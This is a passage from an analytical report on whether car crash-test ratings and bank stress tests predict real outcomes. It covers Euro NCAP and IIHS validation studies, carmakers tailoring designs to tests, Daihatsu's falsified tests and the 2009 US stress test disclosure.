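They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or none, which is a fair summary of the uncorrected figures. But three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than two-star cars, and correcting for weight reduces their advantage over two-star cars from 34% to 16%. After this correction, four-star cars keep an advantage of 21% over two-star cars and 29% over unrated ones. The four-star row contains only 59 crashes, however, and the usual formula gives its uncorrected $R$ a 95% range of about 0.47 to 0.89, much wider than the published standard deviation of 0.03 would imply.

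The stars made no difference when all injuries, most of them minor, were counted together. Lie and Tingvall found this worrying because police classify many neck injuries as minor even though some cause lasting harm. They also checked whether designing for a severe crash had made cars worse in milder ones. They found no sign of this in impacts from 90% to 110% of average severity, but their method could not assess very mild crashes.

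Both worked in road safety research, Lie at the Swedish National Road Administration and Tingvall at an Australian university. They cautioned that although makers who care about safety tend to do well in the test, a car designed entirely for the test might not do well on the road. Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997 and the crash data end in early 2000, so makers must have designed many of these cars before seeing any star ratings. That makes the caveat more important, because a link between ratings and safety on the road found in such cars may weaken once everyone designs for the test.

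Data from Germany gave the same ranking of the stars and put them in perspective. Pastor, in *Paired-Comparison Study*, work done at Germany's federal highway research institute and funded by the European Commission, treated each head-on crash as a contest, which the car with the less injured driver won. In this model each car has a strength $\eta$, and car $i$ beats car $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_i+\eta_j}$$

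When two cars of equal weight collided, the driver of a four-star car fared better than the driver of a one-star car about 70% of the time. But a weight advantage of only 10% gave the heavier car's driver about a 60% chance of faring better in an otherwise equal collision, and a 2,000 kg one-star car was roughly an even match for a 1,500 kg four-star car. Women also had nearly twice the injury risk of men, enough to cancel the four-star car's advantage when a woman drove it and a man drove the one-star car. The ratings reflected a real difference in safety, but a buyer who looked only at stars would have missed weight, the biggest influence on which driver fared worse.

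Later work used ratings from Folksam, a Swedish insurer that rates car models by what happened to people in real crashes. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, one of whom worked for Folksam, compared its ratings with Euro NCAP's and found that the two were correlated. In a further comparison, the risk of serious or fatal injury was 23% (±8 percentage points) lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 68% (±32 percentage points) lower.

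The largest analysis, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, 2019), used 202,360 two-car crashes reported to Swedish police. Compared with two-star cars, five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury (plus or minus 4 points), a 40% lower risk of death (plus or minus 16) and a 42% lower risk of permanent impairment. Lie and Tingvall had estimated a 12% reduction per star, so a three-star gap should have lowered the risk of serious or fatal injury by about a third. The drop to 22% could mean that the stars became less informative as carmakers learned the test, but it is weak evidence of this because Euro NCAP also changed its rating scheme between the two studies.

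Among 1,259 front-seat occupants in British crashes between 1996 and 2008 that most resembled the frontal test, better Euro NCAP scores went with no statistically significant reduction in deaths or serious injuries. The odds of a serious head injury for drivers of cars in two lower bands were 0.6 and 0.8 times those for drivers of the best cars, with uncertainty ranges of 0.2 to 1.7 and 0.3 to 2.1. If the best cars cut the risk by 30%, those figures should be around 1.4, which is inside both ranges. The British data therefore neither confirm nor contradict the Swedish result. Ford, Nissan and Toyota helped fund the collection of the crash data, though the researchers declared themselves independent of the funders.

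Pedestrian star ratings also predicted injuries on the road. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, found that where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, pedestrians hit by two-star cars had a 17% lower risk of permanent impairment than those hit by one-star cars. Their risk of more severe impairment was 38% lower. Yet carmakers had done little about these scores for a decade, so a rating can predict harm quite well without leading manufacturers to change the product.

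### Side crashes and a newer frontal test

The largest effect for a whole grading scale comes from the IIHS side test, and it was measured with a different method. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund, 2011) divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes by the estimated number involved in such crashes. The study covered 2000 to 2009 and included only vehicles with head and torso side airbags as standard equipment, to show what the rating added beyond the airbags.

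In left-side crashes, 347 of every 100,000 drivers died in vehicles rated "poor" for driver protection, compared with 92 of every 100,000 in vehicles rated "good". After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, Teoh and Lund estimated that the risk of death was 70% lower in "good" vehicles than in "poor" ones, 64% lower in "acceptable" ones and 49% lower in "marginal" ones. When they put all the parts of the rating into one model, only the strength of the car's side still predicted deaths, and the injury readings from the crash-test dummies added nothing significant.

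The 70% figure is probably too high. The study does not compare vehicles in the same crash, so differences between drivers can affect the result, and age and sex only partly capture how people drive. Per registered vehicle, "good" vehicles had a death rate 68% lower than "poor" ones in crashes on the occupant's own side, but also 65% lower in rear crashes, which the side test does not imitate. Teoh and Lund reply that a strong cabin helps in many kinds of crash and that the grades were less consistently related to deaths in the other kinds. Both points are reasonable, but a side rating that predicts rear-crash deaths almost as well as side-crash deaths presumably also reflects other differences between the vehicles or their owners.

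IIHS found a much smaller effect for its newer frontal test, in which only a quarter of the vehicle's width hits the barrier. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) estimated that drivers of "good" vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of "poor" ones. By the time this test began in 2012, nearly every vehicle was "good" in the older offset test, so the worst structures were already gone. The test also represents one type of frontal crash, while the study counted deaths in all of them. A publisher that keeps adding harder tests should probably expect each one to predict less of the remaining harm.

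IIHS is again judging its own programme in all of these studies, but the insurers who fund it gain from fewer injuries, so their incentive is better than a carmaker's.

### Where ratings and outcomes came apart

Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, accounted for differences between drivers in another way. They used model lines that testers had crashed more than once and checked whether the death rate changed when the rating did. The buyers of one model line probably stay fairly similar from one version to the next. But a redesign that improves a rating can also bring other safety improvements, so the method controls for differences between drivers better than for other changes to the car.

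Passenger cars with one to four federal stars had significantly higher death risks than those with five, and the IIHS offset ratings also predicted deaths in cars. But under both programmes, trucks with the worst possible rating had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best, according to VCU News (2007), published by the researchers' own university. Harless said that car buyers could use the scores, but that truck buyers had no evidence that the ratings meant anything. Insurance Journal reported that Harless and Hoffer urged caution about the IIHS results, especially for trucks, because few model lines had been through that test twice.

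They also suggested why earlier studies disagreed. Studies of crashes very like the laboratory test generally found that scores predicted harm, while studies of other crashes found little or no relationship. Kahane's study of head-on collisions is in the first group. It's unclear why trucks should differ. One possibility is that a heavy truck rarely hits anything as rigid as the barrier, so the test is less informative about the crashes that kill truck drivers.

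The driver's frontal-test rating was more closely linked to injuries in the back seat than the side-test ratings were, even though the side test had a dummy there and the frontal test did not. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Association Between NCAP Ratings and Real-world Rear Seat Occupant Risk of Injury* matched 18,218 crashed vehicles to their federal ratings. Belted people in the back were injured in 1.4% of cases when the car had five stars for the driver in the frontal test, and in 2.6% when it had fewer. Side-test stars made almost no difference, with 1.7% injured at five stars and 1.8% at fewer for the driver rating, and 1.6% and 1.8% for the passenger rating.

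The frontal result may therefore partly reflect differences in the cars' age or in who buys them, which these simple percentages do not adjust for. The lack of a side result is also weaker evidence against the side rating than it seems, because the percentages cover all crashes. If a quarter of the injuries came from side crashes, and five stars prevented 30% of those, the overall rate would fall only from 1.8% to about 1.7%. The researchers found a difference of about that size. They said their results might not be final, and their project's advisers included people from Ford, Fiat Chrysler, Toyota and an insurer.

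In 2024, a safety researcher who had once supported the federal frontal test criticized it more broadly. The test crashes a car into a barrier at 35 mph, and the rebound brings the total change in speed to about 39 mph. In American crash data for 1994 to 2015, speed changes of 35 to 40 mph accounted for 0.33% of frontal crashes involving belted occupants and 8.6% of severe injuries. About half of severe injuries happened at speed changes below 26 mph. The researcher accepts that the test led to big improvements in car structures and restraints in its early years, but argues that since about 2000 makers have only tuned belts and airbags to earn stars. The researcher also argues that the stiffer structures that help at high speed may have made slower crashes worse.

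In a comparison of 31 crash tests of small and midsize cars, the driver's average head-injury score fell by 40% between cars built around 1980 and those built around 1990. By 2020 it was 76% below the 1980 level, but the changes after 1990 were not statistically significant.

The evidence from the road is much less convincing. Belted drivers had a 1.66% risk of serious injury in frontal crashes in cars from before 1990 and a 1.39% risk in cars from 2010 onwards, with standard errors of about a third of a percentage point on each. The critique concludes that the risk did not change meaningfully over fifty model years. But with errors that large, the figures are compatible with both no improvement and a fall of more than half. The comparison also doesn't pair cars in the same crash. In Sweden, Kullgren and colleagues had found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 58% lower in models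 launched in 2015–18 than in models launched in 1980–84. That finding is hard to reconcile with the critique's conclusion, though it does not show that crash tests caused the improvement.

The 8.6% figure also means less than it seems to. A test at one speed can make cars safer at other speeds if the same structures matter, and Kahane made roughly this point thirty years earlier. Few real head-on collisions resemble the test, so any correlation with deaths suggests that the scores are informative about a much wider range of crashes. This answers the complaint about coverage for cars of the 1980s, but not the complaint about tuning, which concerns cars that makers designed with the test in mind. The critic reported no conflict of interest and complained that NHTSA's papers almost never respond to criticism.

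### What a rating needs before anyone can check it

Checking a rating this way requires data on a very large number of crashes. Pastor started with 981,627 vehicles from German police records, of which 235,047 were models that Euro NCAP had tested. Only 1,963 head-on crashes involved two such models, and only 495 of those killed or seriously injured somebody. In 174 of them both drivers were equally badly hurt, and in another 101 the two cars had the same number of stars. That left 220 crashes for the comparison, enough to distinguish the bottom of the scale from the top but not each star from the next. In the invented example above, 15 crashes instead of 150 would have been too few to distinguish a car that cut the risk by two thirds from one that raised it by half.

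Checking a rating also requires detailed records of outcomes. American authorities keep a census of fatal crashes, and Swedish police grade each injury as minor, severe or fatal. But the Swedish reports left out which part of the body was injured and where the car was hit, so Lie and Tingvall could not check the front and side scores separately. Far less is recorded about harm from AI misuse than about car crashes.

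The records must identify the product precisely enough to match it to the tested version. Cars have identification numbers, and German registration codes distinguish versions of a model by engine and chassis. Kahane's team still had to check each match. They accepted a later model year only if the maker had left the car basically unchanged since the test, and they accepted nearly identical cars sold under different names, such as the Dodge Omni and Plymouth Horizon. Matching would be much harder for a product that changes every few weeks under one name.

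Finally, a rating can be checked against deaths and injuries only if vehicles receive different ratings. *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts of vehicles with good side-impact protection ratings* (Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) reports that 93% of vehicles from model years 2012 to 2014 were rated "good", the top grade, in the IIHS side test, while side impacts still accounted for about a quarter of occupant deaths in 2012. When nearly every vehicle gets the top grade, few lower-rated vehicles are left for comparison. IIHS researchers got around this by using the measurements behind the grades. Mueller describes a 2019 analysis in which better measurements, such as less movement of the pillar between the doors, were associated with a lower risk of death, whether or not they changed the grade. Outside researchers can do the same only if the publisher releases the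 measurements as well as the grade.

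## Finding designs that pass the test without being safer

Real-world crash records take years to build up, and by then makers may have redesigned their cars around the test. A ratings publisher can look for gaming much sooner by changing the test slightly and running it again.

### Changing something that should not matter

The publisher retests products that already score well, changing only one feature of the test that should make no difference to a generally safe product, such as which front corner of the car hits the barrier. If the scores hold, the makers probably made the products safer in general. If the scores fall, the makers may have fitted the products to the details of the published test.

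Scores can also fall on an altered test even if makers did not design to the original. The altered test may be harder, in which case even a design not tailored to the original would do worse. Some products with the top grade were also lucky, and because a top grade can only stay the same or drop, even an exact repeat would lower their average a little. The publisher therefore needs to know how much results vary between identical tests. It also helps to have a comparison case in which makers had a reason to do well on both versions.

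### The small-overlap test on both sides of the car

By 2012, when IIHS added a small-overlap test, most models had long been rated "good" in its 40% offset test. In the new test, 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid five-foot-tall barrier at 40 mph, much like the corner of a car hitting a tree or pole. In the first round, only 3 of 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars earned "good" or "acceptable" (Claims Journal, 2012). Four were rated "poor", including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4.

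Adrian Lund, the institute's president, said that most makers designed their vehicles to ace the existing frontal tests, Automotive Fleet reported. But the 2012 results alone are not good evidence of gaming, because a car could be well designed for wider impacts and still fail in a small-overlap crash. Such a crash bypasses most of the structure that absorbs energy at the front of a car, so the cabin has to withstand much more of the force.

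Carmakers responded quickly with redesigns. In *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) found three strategies. Carmakers reinforced the cabin, fitted fender structures that absorb energy, or added parts that engage the barrier and push the car sideways so that it glances off. In eight models that IIHS crashed before and after the changes, intrusion into the cabin fell by 6 to 45 cm. But in three cases the dummy's risk of injury rose, because the new structure changed how the car moved or slowed down and the carmaker had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough.

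By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a "good" rating. To find out whether front passengers had gained as much as drivers, IIHS took seven small SUVs rated "good" on the driver's side and crashed them at the same speed on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a "good" rating on that side.

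| Vehicle | Provisional passenger-side rating | Passenger side compared with driver side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical structure; a dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion, though the two sides looked alike |
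| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion, though the two sides looked alike |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more intrusion; visibly different structure |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more intrusion; visibly different structure |

The one-in-seven figure overstates the problem somewhat. The CR-V's small difference could be normal variation between tests, and the Encore lost its grade because of its airbags, not its structure. But the other four had clearly weaker passenger sides. The RAV4's door opened, which could let a passenger fall out, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off completely. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), the study behind these results, also attributes the different ratings mainly to higher intrusion.

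Looking under the bumper would have caught only two of those four. IIHS thinks the Forester and the CX-5 probably had different or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, a difference that isn't visible from outside. To find this kind of design, a publisher has to run the altered test.

The two sides of a car are not perfectly comparable, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's footwell. As a control, IIHS crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older 40% test, and both would have been rated "good". Makers had a reason to strengthen both sides for that test, because many models are sold worldwide and testers in right-hand-drive countries run it on the opposite side. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, and it had run it only on the driver's side. The RAV4 did well on both sides in the 40% test but was weak on the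 passenger's side in the small-overlap test. The 40% test is easier to pass, which may explain part of the contrast, but incentives seem like the better explanation.

Whether this counts as gaming is debatable. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. The later IIHS study of deaths found that drivers did benefit, though modestly. The rating accurately reflected how well the car protected its driver, but many buyers probably took "good" to describe the whole front of the car and were misled. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014.

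### What makers did about the passenger side

In the 2016 release, IIHS warned that it might add a passenger-side rating to its award criteria. In October 2017, it made a "good" or "acceptable" passenger-side result a condition of its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports the first results. All 13 cars were rated "good" on the driver's side. On the passenger side, ten were rated "good", one "acceptable" and two "marginal". None had a structure rated "marginal" or "poor". The most common problem was now airbags that protected the passenger's head inconsistently.

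The comparison with 2016 is loose, because midsize cars are not small SUVs and makers must have started designing some of them before the warning. Becky Mueller, who led the work at IIHS, thought some makers had clearly been paying attention. She also noted that the improved airbags seemed designed for a second test that the government was considering. Small SUVs give a closer comparison. Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reported that five of seven were rated "good" in a later round, against one of seven in the 2016 experiment. These were different models, so some of the improvement may come from which SUVs IIHS picked.

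Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year, and the Escape was rated "poor" on the passenger's side, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018).

A bad result in the altered test is hard to interpret without the original result. The Ford Explorer was "poor" on the passenger's side, with 15 inches of intrusion, but according to FenderBender its structure had also been "poor" on the driver's side, so the weakness was not specific to one side. A good grade can also hide a difference between the sides. The Mazda 6 had 9 inches of intrusion on the passenger's side and 5 inches at the same place on the driver's side, but it still earned a "good" rating because its belts and airbags protected the dummies.

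There is less evidence that the passenger-side rating saves lives. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, the institute's study of deaths covered only the driver-side test because the passenger seat is often empty.

### Narrow engineering, favourable versions and fraud

The word "gaming" covers several practices that a publisher has to catch in different ways. One is narrow engineering, in which the maker improves the real product but only where it is tested. A publisher can expose this by changing the test slightly. The one-sided SUVs are examples. If the 2024 critique is right that makers now merely tune belts and airbags to the federal frontal test, that is another example.

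A maker can also improve only the version of a product that it expects the tester to choose. IIHS usually tests the body style that sells best. For the 2015 Ford F-150 pickup, that was the crew cab, which has four full doors. The crew cab earned "good" ratings in all five crash evaluations. Ford had given it "wheel blockers", bars on the frame that push the front wheels away from the cabin in a small-overlap crash. The extended cab, which has smaller rear doors, had none. IIHS tested the extended cab after the trade paper Automotive News pointed this out, according to Gardner Web's *Ford F-150 Super Cab Scores Poorly in IIHS Safety Test*.

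IIHS (2015) rated the extended cab "marginal" overall and "poor" for structure. The crash pushed the steering column back nearly 8 inches, and the dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the instrument panel. Many buyers would have chosen this version, since 43% of pickups from model year 2013 had extended cabs and 50% had crew cabs. The federal programme's ratings did not show the difference, because all three cab styles had received five stars for front and side protection.

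IIHS, not Ford, chose the crew cab for testing, and Ford may have left the other versions unchanged because of cost or production schedules. But Zuby said Ford had added the parts to earn the rating and the award. After the extended cab's "marginal" rating became public, Ford fitted it with wheel blockers from the 2016 model year and its rating rose to "good", as IIHS's *2018 Ford F-150* records. According to Consumer Reports, Ford planned the same changes for the regular cab. Banks that sell assets just before a stress test do something similar.

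The obvious remedy is to test more than one version, or to state which version the score covers. Since 2016 Euro NCAP has given some cars two ratings, one for the equipment fitted to every version sold in Europe and a higher one for the car with an optional safety pack. The maker has to sell the pack as a standalone option and fit it to a minimum share of cars, so it can't earn the higher rating with equipment that hardly anyone gets.

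Makers that submit their own results can also improve a rating by choosing which results to submit. IIHS accepts video and data from a maker's own passenger-side crash if the model is already rated "good" on the driver's side, and it runs occasional audits. This lets it rate more vehicles than it has time to crash. But if a borderline car has an even chance of reaching "acceptable" in any one crash, a maker that crashed three and submitted only the best result would reach it seven times in eight. In practice this is limited because each attempt destroys a car, but repeating a test on an AI model costs very little. A publisher can prevent this by asking for the results of every run.

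#### Daihatsu's falsified tests

In fraud, the maker falsifies the test itself. In April 2023, Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, admitted that it had altered the front-door lining for side-collision tests of cars it had developed for overseas markets (Daihatsu, 2023). Insurance Journal (2023) reported that it had cut a notch into the lining to reduce the risk that the door interior would break with a sharp edge when the side airbag went off. The cars on sale did not have the notch. Customers had bought 88,123 of them by the end of March, mostly Toyota Yaris Ativs.

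An outside committee then found a further 174 irregularities across 25 categories of test and 64 models, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Some test cars had a different airbag control unit from the one in production. Daihatsu had also copied data from one side of a car to the other and used timers to make airbags fire, according to AP News' *Japanese carmaker that faked safety tests sees long wait to reopen factories* (2024). The oldest cases dated from 1989, Fortune (2023) reported, but irregularities became more common from 2014. Toyota had been taking more models from other makers since 2013 and said that the extra work might have been a burden on Daihatsu.

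These were approval tests, which a model must pass before going on sale, not public ratings, so the case offers little evidence about whether star ratings tempt makers into fraud. Japan's transport ministry could also punish Daihatsu in a way that no ratings body can. It revoked the approval of three models, according to Toyota.

The fraud did not necessarily make the cars dangerous either. Daihatsu said the cars with the altered doors met the legal standards when it retested them with the proper parts. In its December notice, Toyota identified only one case that might break the law, concerning whether the doors of two models unlock after a side crash to let people out. It said TÜV Rheinland Japan, an outside testing company, had confirmed the checks in the other cases.

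In September 2023, five months after the admission, Southeast Asia's crash-test programme, ASEAN NCAP, gave five stars to the Toyota Vios, as the Yaris Ativ is called in some countries. Its *The 2023 Toyota Vios Achieved 5-Star Under the 2021-2025 Protocol* (2023) reports a total score of 78.70 out of 100. This is consistent with Daihatsu's claim that the car itself was sound, but an overall score can't show whether a door panel breaks safely.

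Fraud in approval tests can also raise public ratings if the ratings body accepts a maker's certificate as proof. From 2023, a car had to meet a United Nations side-pole standard before ASEAN NCAP would give it points for head protection technology. Daihatsu had improperly certified the hybrid Toyota Raize to that same standard. Toyota's *Notice of Wrongdoing by Daihatsu in Collision Tests* (2023) disclosed this after 56,111 of the cars had been sold.

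A new test would not have revealed the notch as long as Daihatsu prepared the test cars, because Daihatsu could have prepared them for that test too. Somebody reported the practice inside the company. An outside tester could have avoided the problem by buying cars anonymously from dealers, since those cars had no notch.

### When nearly every car gets the top grade

Nearly every car that the American programme rated for model year 2020 had four or five stars. Lee Vinsel, a historian of car regulation quoted in *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, said that makers knew exactly what they had to do to ace the tests each year. Real safety improvements also produce high ratings, so ratings crowded at the top of the scale don't prove gaming. But the crowding makes gaming harder to notice and leaves buyers little to compare.

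In 2013 NHTSA asked for comments on an overhaul of its ratings programme, and in December 2015 it published a plan that would have brought the programme much closer to Euro NCAP's. The agency intended to start in 2018, but it received more than 300 comments, the administration changed, and the plan had not taken effect by early 2021. The programme still had only five tests, unchanged for about a decade, while Euro NCAP ran 21. NHTSA said it was considering numerous additions. Much of the problem was procedural, because a federal revision takes several rounds of notice and comment and seldom fits within one presidential term.

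European ratings have also clustered at the top, despite regular revisions. In one batch under the rules that ended in 2025, 18 of 23 cars earned five stars. Euro NCAP advised buyers to start with the stars, then look at the percentage scores behind them. The BMW 2 Series Gran Coupé, for example, performed well overall but got four stars because it scored 78% for protecting adults.

Euro NCAP replaced the whole scheme in 2026. From 2009 it had scored adult occupants, child occupants, vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, and driver-assistance technology, as *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains. The new scheme follows the course of a crash instead:

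- Safe Driving covers technology that helps the driver before any danger arises.
- Crash Avoidance covers warnings and automatic intervention in a critical moment.
- Crash Protection covers the structure, belts, airbags and other parts that limit injury.
- Post-Crash Safety covers rescue information and help for the emergency services.

Each stage is scored out of 100, and a car must reach a minimum in every stage to earn a given number of stars. The scheme's rules (Euro NCAP, 2025) also set limits that can keep a car from earning more stars even when it has enough points. A weak area therefore still limits the stars, as it did under the old scheme. But Crash Protection combines injuries to occupants, pedestrians and cyclists, so a low pedestrian score might be less visible than when it had its own heading.

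It is also harder to tailor a car to some of the new tests. Euro NCAP now checks on real roads as well as on a track whether a car gives its driver the correct speed limit, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article by a European road-safety group. Bodyshop Magazine's *Euro NCAP announces overhaul of testing procedures* reports that the crash tests also represent a wider range of body sizes. With these changes, the rating includes some of the variation that IIHS tried in its 2016 experiment.

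### What each remedy costs in comparability

All of these remedies make it harder to compare scores over time. The American programme instead kept its tests the same for about a decade. A five-star rating meant roughly the same at the end of that period as at the beginning, but by then the stars hardly distinguished one new car from another.

When a rating body adopts a harder test, its new ratings can't be compared directly with its old ones. IIHS reduced this problem when it introduced a tougher side test in 2021, with results for 20 small SUVs. It published the old and new ratings side by side and kept the old test as the award requirement until 2023, according to *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021). Readers could use the cars with both ratings to estimate how an old rating translates to the new test. This only works if enough cars have both ratings, and it works badly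 if nearly all of them were rated "good" on the old test.

Expiry stops people from comparing an old five-star car with a new one as though the stars meant the same thing. But a rating lapses after six years even if the car has not changed, so someone choosing between two seven-year-old cars has no current rating for either. The publisher can help these buyers by keeping expired results available with their dates and protocols.

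When the weakest area caps the overall rating, the rating can change abruptly. If a publisher raises the minimum in one area, a car can lose a star although it is just as safe as before. Readers can see the reason if the publisher also releases the score for each area, but this stops working when the areas change. For example, Euro NCAP's 2026 stages have no separate heading for child occupants, so the child-occupant percentage it published under the old scheme has no direct successor.

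Tests on real roads are less repeatable than tests on a track, because two cars may encounter different signs, traffic and weather. A small difference between scores from different years may therefore be due to the route rather than the cars.

Buying test cars anonymously delays the result until the car is on sale, and switching from maker-supplied to purchased cars also makes scores harder to compare across the switch. If scores fell that year, the cars might be worse, or the samples makers supplied earlier might have been unusually good. The publisher could find out by buying a few models it had already rated and repeating the old test on them.

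## Deciding whether to name weak banks: the tests of 2009 to 2011

Publishing a bad stress-test result can weaken a bank, because lenders who read it may withdraw their money, whereas publishing a bad crash-test result doesn't make a car less safe. Regulators nevertheless named weak banks three times between 2009 and 2011, once in the United States and twice in Europe. The American release went well, but in Europe the best-known trouble came from banks that had passed.

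### The choice in the spring of 2009

The US government announced its test on 10 February 2009, during a banking panic. The test covered the 19 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Supervisors would test all 19 at the same time against the same hypothetical recession.

The case for publishing the results rested on the view that investors had panicked because they couldn't tell sound banks from insolvent ones, so they avoided both or demanded a steep discount. Publishing each bank's results by name would let money return to the sound ones. Goldstein and Sapra give an older example of the harm poor disclosure can do. In the 1980s, American savings and loan associations recorded their mortgages at their original value, even though rising interest rates had made them worth much less. Valuing the mortgages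 at market prices would arguably have exposed the insolvent lenders much earlier and made the clean-up cheaper.

Opponents of naming weak banks feared a run on the lowest-ranked ones. According to *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010), some analysts also worried that the government would close or nationalise banks that did badly, while others expected a whitewash.

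Secrecy might not have prevented a run, though. A bank with a good result has a strong incentive to disclose it, and once several banks have done so, investors can work out which of the others are likely to be weak. More than 150 officials and experts had worked on the test, so the results could also have leaked. Without an official release, they would probably have come out anyway, in a less orderly way.

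The authorities spent the three months before the results explaining what would happen to banks that did badly. They announced the test together with the Capital Assistance Program, under which the Treasury would supply capital to banks that could not raise it from investors. In late February the Treasury published the terms, and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise a bank "when it just isn't necessary". The Federal Reserve described its method on 24 April. On 6 May, the day before the results, a joint statement by Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues (2009), *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, set the deadlines for banks to make up any shortfall. By then supervisors had said what standard a bank had to meet, what it would have to do if it fell short, and what they would do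 themselves. Goldstein and Sapra suggest that this preparation was an important reason for the test's success.

### What came out on 7 May

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) listed each bank's projected losses by type of loan, the income and reserves available to absorb them, and any capital shortfall. In the test's hypothetical recession, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and did not grow in 2010, and house prices fell by another 22%. The 19 banks together would lose about $600 billion over the two years. They would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans, a larger share than American banks lost in the worst two years of the 1930s.

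To pass, a bank had to have Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, and the common-share part alone had to reach 4%. Tier 1 capital is the regulators' term for a bank's better-quality capital, including common shares, which absorb losses first, and some other instruments such as preferred shares. Risk-weighted assets are a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

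Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $5 billion of common capital and $5 billion of preferred shares, and loses $3 billion in the test. It still has $7 billion of Tier 1 capital, enough to meet the Tier 1 requirement. But only $2 billion of that is common capital, which is $2 billion short of the $4 billion required. The bank can close the gap without raising new money by persuading holders of $2 billion of preferred shares to swap them for common shares.

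Nearly all of the real shortfall was of this kind. Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by a combined $185 billion based on their accounts for the end of 2008. The Federal Reserve lowered this figure to $74.6 billion after adjusting for events since then.

| Bank | Shortfall at end of 2008 ($bn) | Shortfall announced in May 2009 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 |
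| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 |

Citigroup accounts for $87.1 billion of the $110.4 billion difference between the two totals, and its figure includes an exchange of preferred shares it had announced in February. Most people saw only the smaller total, which was accurate, but much of the improvement came from making existing investors bear losses earlier rather than from new money. The Federal Reserve published both columns, so a careful reader could see this.

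Banks that fell short had until 8 June to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. They could apply for Treasury capital worth up to 2% of their risk-weighted assets, or more on request. For all 19 banks, 2% is about $156 billion, roughly twice the announced shortfall. At most of the ten banks that fell short, 2% of the bank's own risk-weighted assets would have covered the gap, but GMAC needed $11.5 billion and would have received only about $3.5 billion without asking for more. A bank that wanted to repay earlier government money had to show it could sell debt with a term of more than five years without a government guarantee, which gave investors a chance to disagree with the supervisors.

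The ten banks and several others then raised $100 billion of common equity, according to *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015). Only GMAC, later Ally Financial, used the Treasury's promise.

### What investors learned

Peristiani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used share prices to find out whether the test had told investors anything new. They first estimated how each bank's shares usually moved with an index of financial companies:

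$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $R_{it}$ is the return on bank $i$'s shares on day $t$, $R_{mt}$ is the return on the index, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the abnormal return, the part that the index does not explain. If a bank's shares usually rise 1.2% when the index rises 1%, and they rise 5% on a day when the index rises 2%, the abnormal return is about 2.6%. They added up these abnormal returns over three days around each announcement, for the 18 banks with traded shares (GMAC had none).

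Investors seem to have known already which banks were short of capital. Shares in the banks that turned out to need capital had fallen relative to the others in January, before the government announced any test. When the results came out, shares in the banks that needed none showed no consistent reaction.

More surprisingly, shares of the banks that did need capital rose on the results. *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) reports that the researchers had expected the opposite. The shares probably rose because investors had feared a larger shortfall. Forecasts of the total had ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion, and the announced figure was about $75 billion.

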